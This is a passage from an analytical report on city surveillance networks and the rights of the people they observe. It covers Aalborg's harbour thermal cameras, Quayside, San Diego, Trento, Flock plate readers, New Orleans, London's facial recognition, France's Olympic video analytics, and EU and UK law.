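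Real falls into the harbour are too rare to provide much training data, and staging them with volunteers is dangerous. The researchers instead dressed an inflatable doll in clothes soaked with hot water, so that it appeared warm on camera, and pushed, threw or kicked it in. They recorded 22 falls this way.

### What the cameras did for people in the water

The cameras have helped rescuers find people. In Port of Aalborg's *Strong focus on preventing accidents at Aalborg's central waterfront*, an emergency service employee says that people on land heard cries from the fjord when it was too dark to see anyone, and that staff used the thermal cameras to find the person. He says the cameras "undoubtedly saved lives", but gives no dates or number of rescues.

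In these cases a passer-by raised the alarm and staff used the cameras to search. The automatic alarm, the original idea, was still not working eight years after the city installed the cameras in 2017. For *Safety on Aalborg's Waterfront* (2025), Signe Nielsen interviewed the municipality and the emergency service and found that a rescue still depended on somebody calling for help. The software also needs adjusting and a new trial period whenever the municipality changes the waterfront's layout.

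This gap is serious because 79% of the people in Denmark who drowned after walking or standing in a harbour area between 2001 and 2022 had been alone. Two young men drowned in Aalborg in autumn 2024, despite the cameras. The municipality has since announced more cameras, according to DK Teknik og Miljø's *Nye trygheds-initiativer i Aalborg efter dødsfald*. Security Sales & Integration's *Milestone Systems Funds Award-Winning Research Project at University of Aalborg* describes research, funded by Milestone, on an alarm that would work without witnesses. The research uses artificial footage of people falling, including cyclists, skaters and wheelchair users.

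Some safety measures do not require observing anyone. In a TrygFonden survey cited by Signe Nielsen, 24% of 269 people who had nearly drowned thought a fence or better railings could have prevented their accident, and 14% mentioned better lighting. Aalborg has replaced about 70 rescue ladders with illuminated ones. The city has long resisted a fence, partly because ships need to dock and people might climb on it. These objections are reasonable but do not apply to the whole waterfront at all times, and a fence also protects someone walking home alone.

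### Testing "narrow surveillance"

Wiewiura and Jeppe Agger Nielsen developed their idea of narrow surveillance from a harbour-front camera project in "a large Scandinavian city". Aalborg fits that description, but other ports might too, so its record is best used to test their three criteria rather than treated as the case the criteria came from.

Aalborg does fairly well on non-identification because rescuers do not need names and the thermal images are coarse. But thermal images can still contain personal information, and Liu also trained software to infer gender from close-up ones.

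Purpose limitation is less secure. The researchers published 8,940 two-minute clips from the harbour, 298 hours in all, each with the time of recording. The clips help other engineers build systems that work in all seasons, but nobody can recall the copies or control what people do with them. Liu also lists new purposes the harbour cameras could serve, including monitoring traffic, outdoor activities and whether people kept their distance during the coronavirus pandemic.

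The third criterion, alignment of interests, is the hardest to check because someone has to decide what the interests of the people being monitored are. In Aalborg, the municipality, the emergency service and TrygFonden jointly assess waterfront safety. Residents have some influence through reporting broken lights and missing lifebuoys, but that is different from deciding how the cameras should be used.

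The answer is easy for a man who has slipped into freezing water and is shouting for help. It is harder for a woman sitting at the water's edge with a drink, who might trigger an early warning and be annoyed when someone comes to check on her. If the system intervenes earlier, it will bother more people who were never going to fall.

Someone who has gone to the water to end their life may not want to be found. Rescuers can defend saving them because most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. But that defence puts what the person will probably want later ahead of what they want now. "Alignment of interests" therefore cannot simply mean that everyone agrees with the operator.

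Other people may avoid being found because they are wanted by the police or hiding from a violent partner. A camera that only rescuers use does them little harm, and would help them if they fell in. But if the police could search the footage, or the partner had a friend in the control room, their interests would no longer match the operator's. The third criterion therefore depends on the second, and a city should state who may receive the images as well as why it collects them.

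### Toronto's Quayside

In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced a plan to build a high-tech district called Quayside on Toronto's waterfront. Its partner was Waterfront Toronto, a development corporation set up by the city, provincial and national governments. Sensors in streets and buildings would help manage such things as traffic, energy and waste.

Residents had trouble finding out what the partners had agreed. Johnson, Hevia and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance Frameworks for Smart Cities*, report that Waterfront Toronto first released a four-page summary of the 29-page agreement and kept the rest confidential. The site covered 12 acres, but documents revealed plans for 350. After protests, the partners published a development plan of more than 1,500 pages, followed by a 482-page appendix on digital matters, which left residents with too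 much to read.

The plan's main safeguard was an "Urban Data Trust", first proposed as a civic data trust. This independent body would have decided who could collect data in the district and on what terms, balancing privacy against innovation and the public interest. Sidewalk Labs would have had to apply like anyone else. Despite its name, the body was not a trust in the legal sense. Legal trustees must act in the interests of their beneficiaries, whereas this body would have had to weigh residents' interests against those of companies.

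The sharpest dispute was over de-identification at source, which means removing identifying information at the sensor, before anyone stores or shares the data. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk Labs, wanted this to be compulsory for everyone. Sidewalk Labs was willing to do it for its own sensors but said it could not force other companies to do the same and would leave that decision to the trust. Cavoukian resigned in October 2018.

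A trust that decides case by case can allow a useful service that a fixed rule would block, such as one that residents sign up for by name. But passers-by would depend on the trust's members to resist every persuasive applicant. A compulsory rule would have guaranteed them a minimum level of privacy, though not complete anonymity. The best arrangement would probably have been a compulsory rule, with a trust to decide whatever the rule didn't settle.

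Neither was ever tested. In autumn 2019 Sidewalk Labs gave up the independent trust and accepted that Waterfront Toronto and its government partners would lead on data governance. It also agreed to limit the project to the original 12 acres. In May 2020, before Waterfront Toronto made its final decision, Sidewalk Labs cancelled the project, citing "unprecedented economic uncertainty" during the pandemic.

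Opponents saw the cancellation as a victory for their campaign. Both explanations could be true. The company had hoped for 350 acres and had less to gain from 12, and the threat to the property market made the smaller project even riskier. There is no way to tell whether the opposition or the pandemic alone would have ended the project.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that publishing information may not be enough, and that residents may want to help develop and run such a project. Government control does not guarantee such involvement either. They describe how Bristol's smart-city programme passed from a joint venture with the university to the council alone. Yet none of the Bristol residents Alsarih and colleagues interviewed could say where their data was stored.

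The people of Toronto avoided being followed because nobody built the sensors. They also gained a say, though late and mainly through protest. It is harder to judge what they lost, since nobody knows how well the promised services would have worked.

### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego bought its sensors as part of an energy-saving lighting upgrade, to study traffic and parking. The council approved the project in 2016, and the city later fitted more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and other sensors. Software on each pole counted vehicles and pedestrians and sent the results to the city.

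This was edge processing, but the poles also kept the original video for about five days. In 2018, police investigating a killing obtained some of it. Many residents learned only the following year that their streetlights had cameras the police could use. Officers later requested footage in hundreds of investigations, and in 2020 they also used it to look for evidence of crimes at racial justice protests.

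The same cameras were recording the same people in the same places, but now detectives were getting footage of individuals, instead of traffic planners getting a count. Video can help convict a killer or clear an innocent suspect, so the new use had benefits. However, the people being recorded had no chance to consider it, and accepting a traffic counter in 2017 did not mean agreeing to let police look for them at a march.

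The mayor suspended use of the cameras in September 2020 until the city had rules for them. In 2022, after almost two more years of argument, the council adopted an ordinance that requires its approval for surveillance technology, with advice from a new privacy board.

In 2023, in an early test of the ordinance, the police asked for 500 streetlight cameras combined with number-plate readers. The privacy board advised against the proposal, but the council approved it. After they were installed, the city again had streetlight cameras, this time openly acknowledged as a police system.

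Residents got a public debate and a vote by elected officials before the cameras went up, which was considerably better than learning about them afterwards. But the debate and vote did not restore the limited purpose for which the city had bought the first cameras, and residents who opposed police use were arguably worse off than if the city had only ever used cameras to count cars.

### Trento's anonymised recordings

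Trento, in northern Italy, took part in two EU-funded research projects, Marvel and Protector. Marvel used street cameras and microphones to develop AI that could detect threats to public safety. Protector was about the safety of places of worship. It combined street video with Twitter messages and YouTube comments, which researchers searched for signs of hatred.

The municipality said it anonymised the recordings. In January 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided the methods were inadequate. Blurring faces and number plates did not hide people's bodies or clothes, or where they were and when. Altering voices left the words intact, and people talking in the street may mention a name, a workplace or a medical appointment. Replacing the username on an online message does little to protect its author if anyone can find them by searching for the text.

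Even with better anonymisation, the municipality would have needed a legal basis for capturing voices, because the microphones picked them up before any software altered them. The Garante found that the municipality had none, since it could not show that scientific research of this kind was among its official tasks. The municipality had also shared data with its project partners, had not properly told people that microphones might record their conversations, and had not shown that it had assessed the risks in advance. The Garante fined it €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data.

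Trento objected that existing law was inadequate for AI that analyses large amounts of data to make cities safer. The objection has some merit, because researchers do need realistic recordings, as the Aalborg team found when it resorted to a doll. But unclear law is a poor reason to record people before settling what is allowed. Worshippers might one day have benefited from a system that could recognise a coming attack, but in the meantime the project collected material about religion, a subject on which people have particular reason to fear being watched.

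The researchers could have paid actors to stage some of the scenes, or asked volunteers to talk near the microphones. That would have cost more and produced less natural data, but the burden would have fallen on the project instead of on pedestrians who did not know they were taking part.

### Why one purpose held

Aalborg's cameras are still used mostly for their original purpose, largely because the emergency service that operates them needs little else from them. It has to find a person in the water within minutes, but it does not need a name, and it has little reason to look at old footage except to reconstruct accidents. San Diego's traffic planners did not need names either, but the poles stored ordinary video that was far more useful to detectives than to planners, so someone was likely to ask for it.

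A narrow purpose also gives people something definite to accept or reject. An Aalborg resident can ask whether the cameras rescue people, and can see that the cameras have not replaced a witness. In Toronto, companies that had not yet applied would have proposed the purposes one at a time. Trento's projects had stated aims, but "public safety" is broad enough to cover almost any recording of a street, and the people in the recordings had never agreed to it.

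Aalborg's arrangement could still change, because the same camera can record ordinary video and a future council under pressure over crime might want that footage. It would be safer to install heat-only cameras and let only the rescue service use them. San Diego's experience suggests adding a harder condition, that nobody may approve a new use merely because the cameras are already there.

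## Camera and plate-reader networks used by police

San Diego may remove the plate readers that its council approved in 2023. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that a council committee voted unanimously in October 2026 to advance a proposal to cancel the city's contract with Flock Safety. Flock is the best-known supplier of plate readers in the United States. When a city joins Flock's national network, police forces across the country can search its cameras, so residents have to consider how officers elsewhere, as well as local ones, might use them.

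### How a search crosses city lines

A Flock camera photographs each passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and records the make, colour and details such as a roof rack, so an officer can search for a white pickup with a ladder on top without knowing its plate number. The software also checks each plate against lists of stolen and wanted vehicles and alerts the police to a match. By default, Flock deletes the records after 30 days.

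Each police agency can keep its records to itself or share them with chosen agencies, its whole state or the whole country. To search other agencies' records nationwide, an agency has to share its own nationwide. An officer enters a plate number and a reason, and a single search covers every agency that has joined. The search is then recorded in each agency's audit log.

A resident of Pflugerville, Texas, found that 459 outside agencies had searched the city's cameras 1.6 million times (Petrovich 2026, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*). Most were probably nationwide searches by officers with no interest in Pflugerville, but any of them could have revealed to a stranger where a local driver had been. The city cancelled its $87,500 contract.

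Police have good reasons to want plate-reader searches, because a suspect can drive out of a city in minutes and witnesses seldom remember a whole plate. In December 2025, a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. Police used Flock's cameras to follow up a tip about a car, which helped them trace his rental vehicle, and they found him dead in New Hampshire. People living near the university had as strong an interest in that search as the police did.

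### What the search logs revealed

Journalists, campaigners and officials have obtained many of the search logs. In 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches that local police had run for federal immigration officers or logged with an immigration-related reason. The same year, a review by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois plate data, despite a state law restricting the use of that data for immigration enforcement.

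Atlanta's records show immigration-related searches by both local police and outside agencies. Bruce (2026) reports in *Atlanta’s surveillance network keeps growing* that local police accounts used search terms such as "locate alien". Outside agencies ran thousands more searches, including 3,254 by the US Border Patrol and 3,383 tied to immigration enforcement. Bruce works for the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group campaigning for tighter rules, but the figures come from the network's own records. Some residents will approve of these searches, but others supported the cameras as a way to catch car thieves, and nobody asked them whether the cameras should also be used for deportation.

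EFF examined more than 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025 and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. For some, police listed a crime such as vandalism, which they may properly investigate at a protest. For others, they gave only "protest" as the reason. These searches were a tiny share of the total, but a person deciding whether to drive to a march doesn't know whether police will search for her car.

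In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman, giving as the reason that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records released later showed that his officers had also opened an investigation into the death of the fetus. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal, and residents there would probably not have agreed to help.

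Officers have also used the network for personal reasons. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, looked up his former girlfriend and her new partner more than 200 times. He entered official-sounding reasons, so the searches looked like police work. The logs probably undercount misuse, because they reveal it most clearly when officers record their real reasons for searching.

### Flock's changes and the cities that left

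Flock ended its pilot programmes with federal agencies in 2025 and removed those agencies from nationwide and statewide searching. A federal agency now needs a city's direct permission, although a friendly local officer could still run the search for it. The company also began blocking searches that mention immigration or abortion in states that restrict such searches, and required officers to choose a type of offence from a list. These filters will stop an officer who does not know the rule, but an officer who does can get past them by choosing another offence.

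Cities kept leaving Flock after the changes. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) cites a count by Secure Justice, a campaign group, of 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone. But Flock said in 2025 that it served about 5,000 communities, so most of its customers had stayed.

Some places objected to plate readers in general. Aleksey (2026) reports in *Flock is out* that Albany, California, let its Flock contract end in September 2026 and also rejected a smaller Motorola network, amid worries about immigration enforcement. The executive of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from deploying Flock cameras, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026), a daily digest of surveillance news.

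Other cities kept the cameras. Oakland's council approved a new Flock contract in December 2025, after residents and shopkeepers who were worried about crime spoke in favour of it. Atlanta chose regulation, and its council passed an ordinance in December 2026 that requires a public inventory of surveillance technology and oversight of its use, according to Toone's *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance* (2026). The proposal before the council in November included a review panel, monthly audits of the police and a ban on vendors profiting from personal data, as The Atlanta Focal's *Atlanta City Council Weighs Surveillance Oversight Ordinance with ACLU-Backed Review Panel* (2026) describes.

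Cameras can stay up after a city cancels its contract. In *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*, the journalist Joel Feder (2026) recounts that four police cars boxed him in after Flock cameras wrongly flagged him, and that his city, Plymouth, dropped the company three months later. A month after that, Flock still would not say when it would remove the cameras, and the police chief unplugged them, according to *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026). A city that wants the option to leave should put a removal date in the contract.

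Police may also monitor residents who argue against the cameras. In October 2026 Crow's Nest carried a report that Orange County's fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool intelligence, had told police to monitor people opposing Flock. If residents are monitored for speaking at council meetings, they may stay silent, and the council won't learn what they think of surveillance.

### New Orleans and the private network

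New Orleans police twice got around the city's rules on face recognition by using someone else's system. City officials promised for over two years that their new crime cameras would not involve face recognition. In November 2020 the police admitted that detectives had been using it since at least 2018, through a state fusion centre. They defended the earlier denials by saying that the city did not own the software, according to *Neighborhoods Watched*, a 2021 investigation by The Lens.

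The council banned the technology a month after that admission and relaxed the ban in 2022. Police could then ask trained examiners at the fusion centre to compare a picture of a particular suspect in a violent crime with stored photographs. Police had to report their use of the technology to the council, and the rule did not allow them to scan passers-by for anyone on a list.

A non-profit called Project NOLA could already do that. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, began building its camera network after growing dissatisfied that the city had none. Home and business owners host the cameras and pay from $20 a month. Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reports that the network grew from about 1,500 cameras in 2015 to over 5,000 by 2025 and added face recognition in 2022. The article is hostile to the project, but it quotes a police spokesman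 who confirmed in 2015 that dispatchers accepted Lagarde's information about crimes in progress.

In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that some of the cameras had been sending officers live alerts since 2023 when the system matched a person to Project NOLA's list. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests, including some for non-violent offences. The ordinance required the police to report these cases to the council, but they had not done so. The police superintendent had paused the automatic alerts in April while she checked whether they complied with the ordinance.

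Supporters could soon point to results. Ten men escaped from the New Orleans jail that May, and Project NOLA's cameras detected two of them in the French Quarter. Police caught one soon afterwards. The network also exists because hundreds of residents and shopkeepers wanted cameras enough to pay for them. But these owners can consent only to the filming of their own doorways, and the cameras face the street. The article describes models that turn, zoom and follow movement.

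Pausing the alerts did not switch off the network, because the ordinance restricted the police and not a private owner. Council members then considered allowing live face recognition under stated conditions. Such a rule might have been an improvement, because it could at least have required reports. But Project NOLA chooses who goes on its list, and its website does not explain how, according to Current Affairs.

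The city has since been more careful with new technology. In August 2026 the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). In September New Orleans refused to take part in a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, as Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*

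### London's face searches

London's Metropolitan Police runs its own live facial recognition system and publishes a record of every deployment. Its latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025). The right-hand column below totals about 240 entries for January to August 2026 from the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

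| | September 2024 to September 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | About 4 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | About 2,370 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 13 |
| Arrests | 962 | About 1,230 |

Eight months of 2026 produced more scans and more arrests than the whole of the earlier year. One person may account for many of these scans, for example by shopping in Croydon every week. False alerts stayed at about one in 200. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for the calendar year 2025, none of which led to an arrest.

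The record also shows that about 860 alerts in 2026, over a third of the total, ended in no action. Nearly all of these were correct matches, so they count as successes in the false alert rate. Some presumably involved people who were obeying court orders, since the police may put people under such orders on the watchlist to check that they comply. Officers usually speak to anyone who triggers an alert, so these people may have to account for themselves whenever they pass a camera.

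The force has a serious case for the system. It says it has made more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, 24% of them for offences against women and girls, and has charged or cautioned over 1,400 people. At Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, the cameras scanned about 293,000 faces in two days, checking them against a list of more than 18,000 that officers could hardly have memorised. The scans contributed to 129 arrests, with one confirmed false alert.

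Critics reply that the arrests are a very small part of police work. Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition* reports that Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, put them at 0.15% of all London arrests over the same period. That figure is a reasonable response to claims that the system has transformed policing, but a weaker argument against its value to a woman whose attacker was found by the cameras.

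Public opinion is less settled than either side suggests. The Metropolitan Police says that about 80% of Londoners support the technology. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which a majority raised concerns about issues including errors, racial bias and privacy. Some people may want the cameras and also worry about them.

### The High Court's decision

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their case against the police in April 2026. According to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), officers stopped Thompson because the software had matched him to his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson himself. The officers doubted that they had the right man, but they still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused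 to give fingerprints. The police later paid him a settlement.

The court had to decide whether the London force's policy of September 2024 left officers so much discretion that they could use the cameras arbitrarily. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its policy was not clear enough about who could go on a watchlist or where officers could place the cameras. London's policy allows officers to use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will be present. Officers must consider whether a less intrusive method would work and whether the cameras might deter people from protesting or worshipping. An alert by itself is not supposed to justify an arrest.

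The judges found these limits clear enough. The claimants had argued that police could in practice choose almost any busy part of London, but the court said that crime data and intelligence determine the hotspots, not the number of passers-by. It also refused to admit a mathematical analysis of how much of the city the policy covered, because the analysis did not help settle the legal question.

The ruling is narrower than the force's celebration of it might suggest. The claimants accepted that police may use the technology and did not argue that scanning millions of people was disproportionate. They also did not bring a claim under the public sector's equality duty, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Carlo intends to appeal, according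 to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*.

Under the policy, each watchlist should suit the purpose of the deployment, but this limit may be weaker in practice. On 6 January 2026, the watchlist had 16,843 names in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. The two lists were probably almost identical, which suggests that the local reason for a deployment has little effect on who is on the list.

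Police have so far mostly used camera vans that leave after a few hours, but they planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest. A van at a station can surprise a wanted man, but he can learn to avoid a permanent camera. People who work in shops on the street can't avoid the cameras and would have their faces scanned every working day.

### France's trial without face recognition

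For the 2024 Olympics, a French law of May 2023 let the police and transport companies test software that scanned camera footage from large gatherings for eight kinds of event and alerted control-room staff. The law banned face recognition and any other biometric identification, so the software could alert staff that someone had entered a closed tunnel but could not identify the person.

An evaluation committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior French judge, reported in January 2025 that the results varied with the place, the camera and the type of event.

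| Event | How well the software detected it |
|---|---|
| Someone entering a forbidden area | Mostly well |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Mostly well |
| Too many people in one place | Mixed |
| An abandoned object | Mixed, with many false alarms |
| A sudden crowd movement | Poorly |
| A person on the ground after a fall | Poorly |
| A fire | Poorly |
| A weapon | Poorly |

The national railway, SNCF, received 270 alerts about abandoned objects. Of these, 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff. A false alarm about a bag sends an employee on a short walk, which may be worth it if one of the other bags contains a bomb. The same error rate would be much harder to accept for weapons, because a false alarm could send armed officers towards a man carrying an umbrella.

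The software was best at detecting events defined by a fixed line or direction, and worse when it had to interpret what people were doing. Yet the people observed would benefit most if it noticed a passenger collapsing or a crowd about to crush someone. It mainly helped operators keep people out of closed areas, though that can also save lives beside a railway line.

Parliament voted in a transport security law to extend the trial to March 2027, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put an extension to the end of 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Critics had warned that a trial for one sporting event would become permanent, and linking it to a second Olympics made that worry more reasonable.

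The ban on identification applied to this software, not to French policing generally. In October 2026 police were reviewing footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest. People walking past a camera cannot tell which rules apply to it.

### Whether the networks reduce or solve crime

Ordinary cameras reduce some crime. A review by Piza and colleagues found a 13% reduction overall, with larger effects where staff actively watched the cameras, but no significant effect on violence. The economist Mikael Priks studied the Stockholm subway, which introduced cameras at different stations at different times. Crime fell by about 25% at stations in the city centre, mainly because there were fewer planned offences such as pickpocketing and robbery, but some of it moved to nearby areas.

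Cameras can also help police investigate crimes. Matthew Ashby examined 251,195 offences recorded on British railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and found it useful in 29%. Nearly every type of crime was more likely to be solved when there was useful footage, except fraud and possession of drugs or weapons. Part of the difference may reflect which cases police chose to work on, but the large number of cases makes the study good evidence that footage helps. Railways have far more cameras than most streets, so the benefit elsewhere may be smaller.

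The evidence on plate readers is more limited. In a randomised trial published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrols with plate readers to half of 30 crime hotspots in two Virginia jurisdictions and found no reduction in crime. The patrols had only a few mobile readers, so the trial provides little evidence about networks of fixed cameras. Christopher Koper and Lum later studied a large fixed network and found signs that police solved more robberies and car thefts.

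Flock claims that its technology helps solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. Two academics oversaw the company's study, but one later told 404 Media that the police data was too varied and incomplete for meaningful analysis. Flock also assumes that police would not have solved the cases in which they used its system without it.

Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide fell more in cities whose police adopted face recognition. They found no sign that racial gaps in arrests widened. This is the best evidence in the technology's favour, but those police mostly used it to search stored photographs after a crime, and forces that bought the software may have improved in other ways at the same time.

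No comparably strong study covers live scanning in the street. The Metropolitan Police reported that offences against women and girls fell by 21% during the Croydon pilot, twice the fall in crime overall. That would be a large benefit if the cameras caused it. The police could test this by choosing several similar town centres and randomly selecting which ones get cameras first.

### How the rules shaped the results

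The four networks differ less in their cameras than in what happens to data about someone nobody is looking for.

| | What it looks for | Who can use the results | Data about everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | Any vehicle an officer searches for | Potentially thousands of agencies | 30 days by default |
| New Orleans | Faces on a private list | Project NOLA and the police it alerts | Footage searchable for up to 30 days, according to the ACLU |
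| London | About 18,000 listed people | Officers at the deployment | Face data deleted at once |
| French trial | Eight kinds of event | Control-room staff | No face data, but ordinary recordings for up to a month |

Because Flock keeps everyone's records, an officer can later search for a woman who was under no suspicion when she drove past. The Texas search depended on this. Police could not run such a search on London's system, because it would already have deleted her face data. But deletion makes it harder to investigate crimes that come to light late. Detectives in Providence needed to know where a car had been before they had any reason to look for it, and a network that kept only watchlist matches would not have had that record.

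Sharing plate records is easier to restrict without losing the benefit. A city could keep the records for its own detectives and let other police forces request a search for a named case, with a local officer checking the reason. Officers looking for immigrants or protesters could then no longer search every camera in the country with one query. The checks would slow a pursuit across several states, so the city might allow immediate searches for a kidnapping or a killing and review each one the next day.

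Limiting the purpose worked in the French trial because the ban applied to the software, whoever operated it. New Orleans limited what its police could do but left the private network free to scan every face and decide whom to look for. To protect people in the French Quarter, the ordinance would also have had to bind the cameras' owner.

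## Legal limits and powers of the people observed

New Orleans restricted its police but not the private camera network that sent them alerts. Laws covering whole countries can leave a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans most live face recognition by police in public places, but the ban does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers. Data protection law covers the supermarket and gives its customers different rights.

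### What the AI Act forbids

Police in the EU may not identify people live in publicly accessible places, by their faces or other bodily traits, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in a serious crime

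For the third purpose, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. It must also be on the list reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)*, which includes murder, kidnapping and drug trafficking but not shoplifting.

The country must first pass a law that allows such searches. Police must then assess the effect on people's rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start the search and apply for approval within 24 hours. The search for the missing girl in South Wales might have qualified. A typical London deployment, with almost 17,000 people on its watchlist, probably would not, because the Act requires police to target specific people.

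Another ban covers software that infers people's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from their bodies. The ban has an exception for law enforcement, as shown in the text published by Prighter. It does not list age or sex, so an advertising screen may still infer those.

The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop therefore cannot use it on its cashiers, but this ban does not cover customers. Since August 2026, the shop has had to tell customers if it uses emotion recognition on them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, describes a further ban on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV footage to build recognition databases.

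Regulators have been able to enforce these bans since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that none had announced any action by early 2026 and that responsibility was spread among many authorities. The lack of announced action may mean that operators are obeying the bans or that nobody is checking.

### Duties that have not started yet

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets looser rules for police who search recorded footage than for those who search a live feed. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person must request approval from a court or another authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. They may not search without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not take action that has an adverse legal effect on someone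 because of a match alone. If the authority refuses approval, they must stop and delete the data.

None of this applies yet because, in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes remote biometric identification. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

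| Rule | Starts |
|---|---|
| Bans on live police identification, sensitive categorisation, and emotion recognition at work and in schools | February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about other emotion recognition and categorisation, with exceptions for fighting crime | August 2026 |
| Approval for searching recorded footage, and assessments of the effect on rights | December 2027 |
| The same high-risk duties for older systems used by public authorities | August 2030 |

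Whether a system counts as older depends on its type and model, not the individual unit. A police force could buy new equipment in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the same model was on the market before December 2027. A private operator with an unchanged older model has no deadline.

The assessment in the table is a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, an operator must describe whom it will affect, how it could harm them and what staff will do if something goes wrong. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the assessment covers a wider range of rights than a data protection assessment, including freedom of expression. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so an ordinary supermarket is exempt. The people affected have no right to vote on the result.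 Police register their systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot read.

The July amendment widened permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A supermarket could use this permission to check whether its system misidentifies Black customers more often than others, but it does not have to.

### Data protection law

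The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to shops and councils. It forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A shop can hardly get consent from everyone who walks in. In 2021 Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.52 million over a system that scanned all its customers to find people whom courts had barred from its shops.

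An operator must also assess the risks before it monitors a public area systematically and on a large scale. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before starting.

People also have a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Operators usually say that a guard or an officer makes the final decision, but a customer could cite this ruling against a shop whose guards remove everyone the software flags, if being thrown out counts as a significant enough effect.

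Under a separate directive, the police may process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and may let software make harmful decisions on its own only if a specific law allows it.

### The United Kingdom's planned law

The AI Act does not bind British police, who work under data protection and human rights law, common-law powers and their own policies. In November 2026 the government promised a specific law on biometrics. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says that the law will cover other public bodies as well as the police and create an independent oversight body.

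That body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Any technology that police use would have to undergo independent tests for bias, and shops would get their own code of practice. The announcement mentions no new remedy for people whom police wrongly stop.

Police would be able to use face recognition only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". With a watchlist as long as London's, officers could honestly believe this of almost any busy street. The condition will restrain them only if the law requires evidence about particular people.

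William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of biometrics and public surveillance cameras. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but noted gaps in it, asking how the law would measure necessity, who would enforce the rules for businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had still not put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. A week later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced a parliamentary investigation into police technology. The government has meanwhile invested £11 million to triple the number of face recognition vans.

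### Biometric lawsuits in the United States

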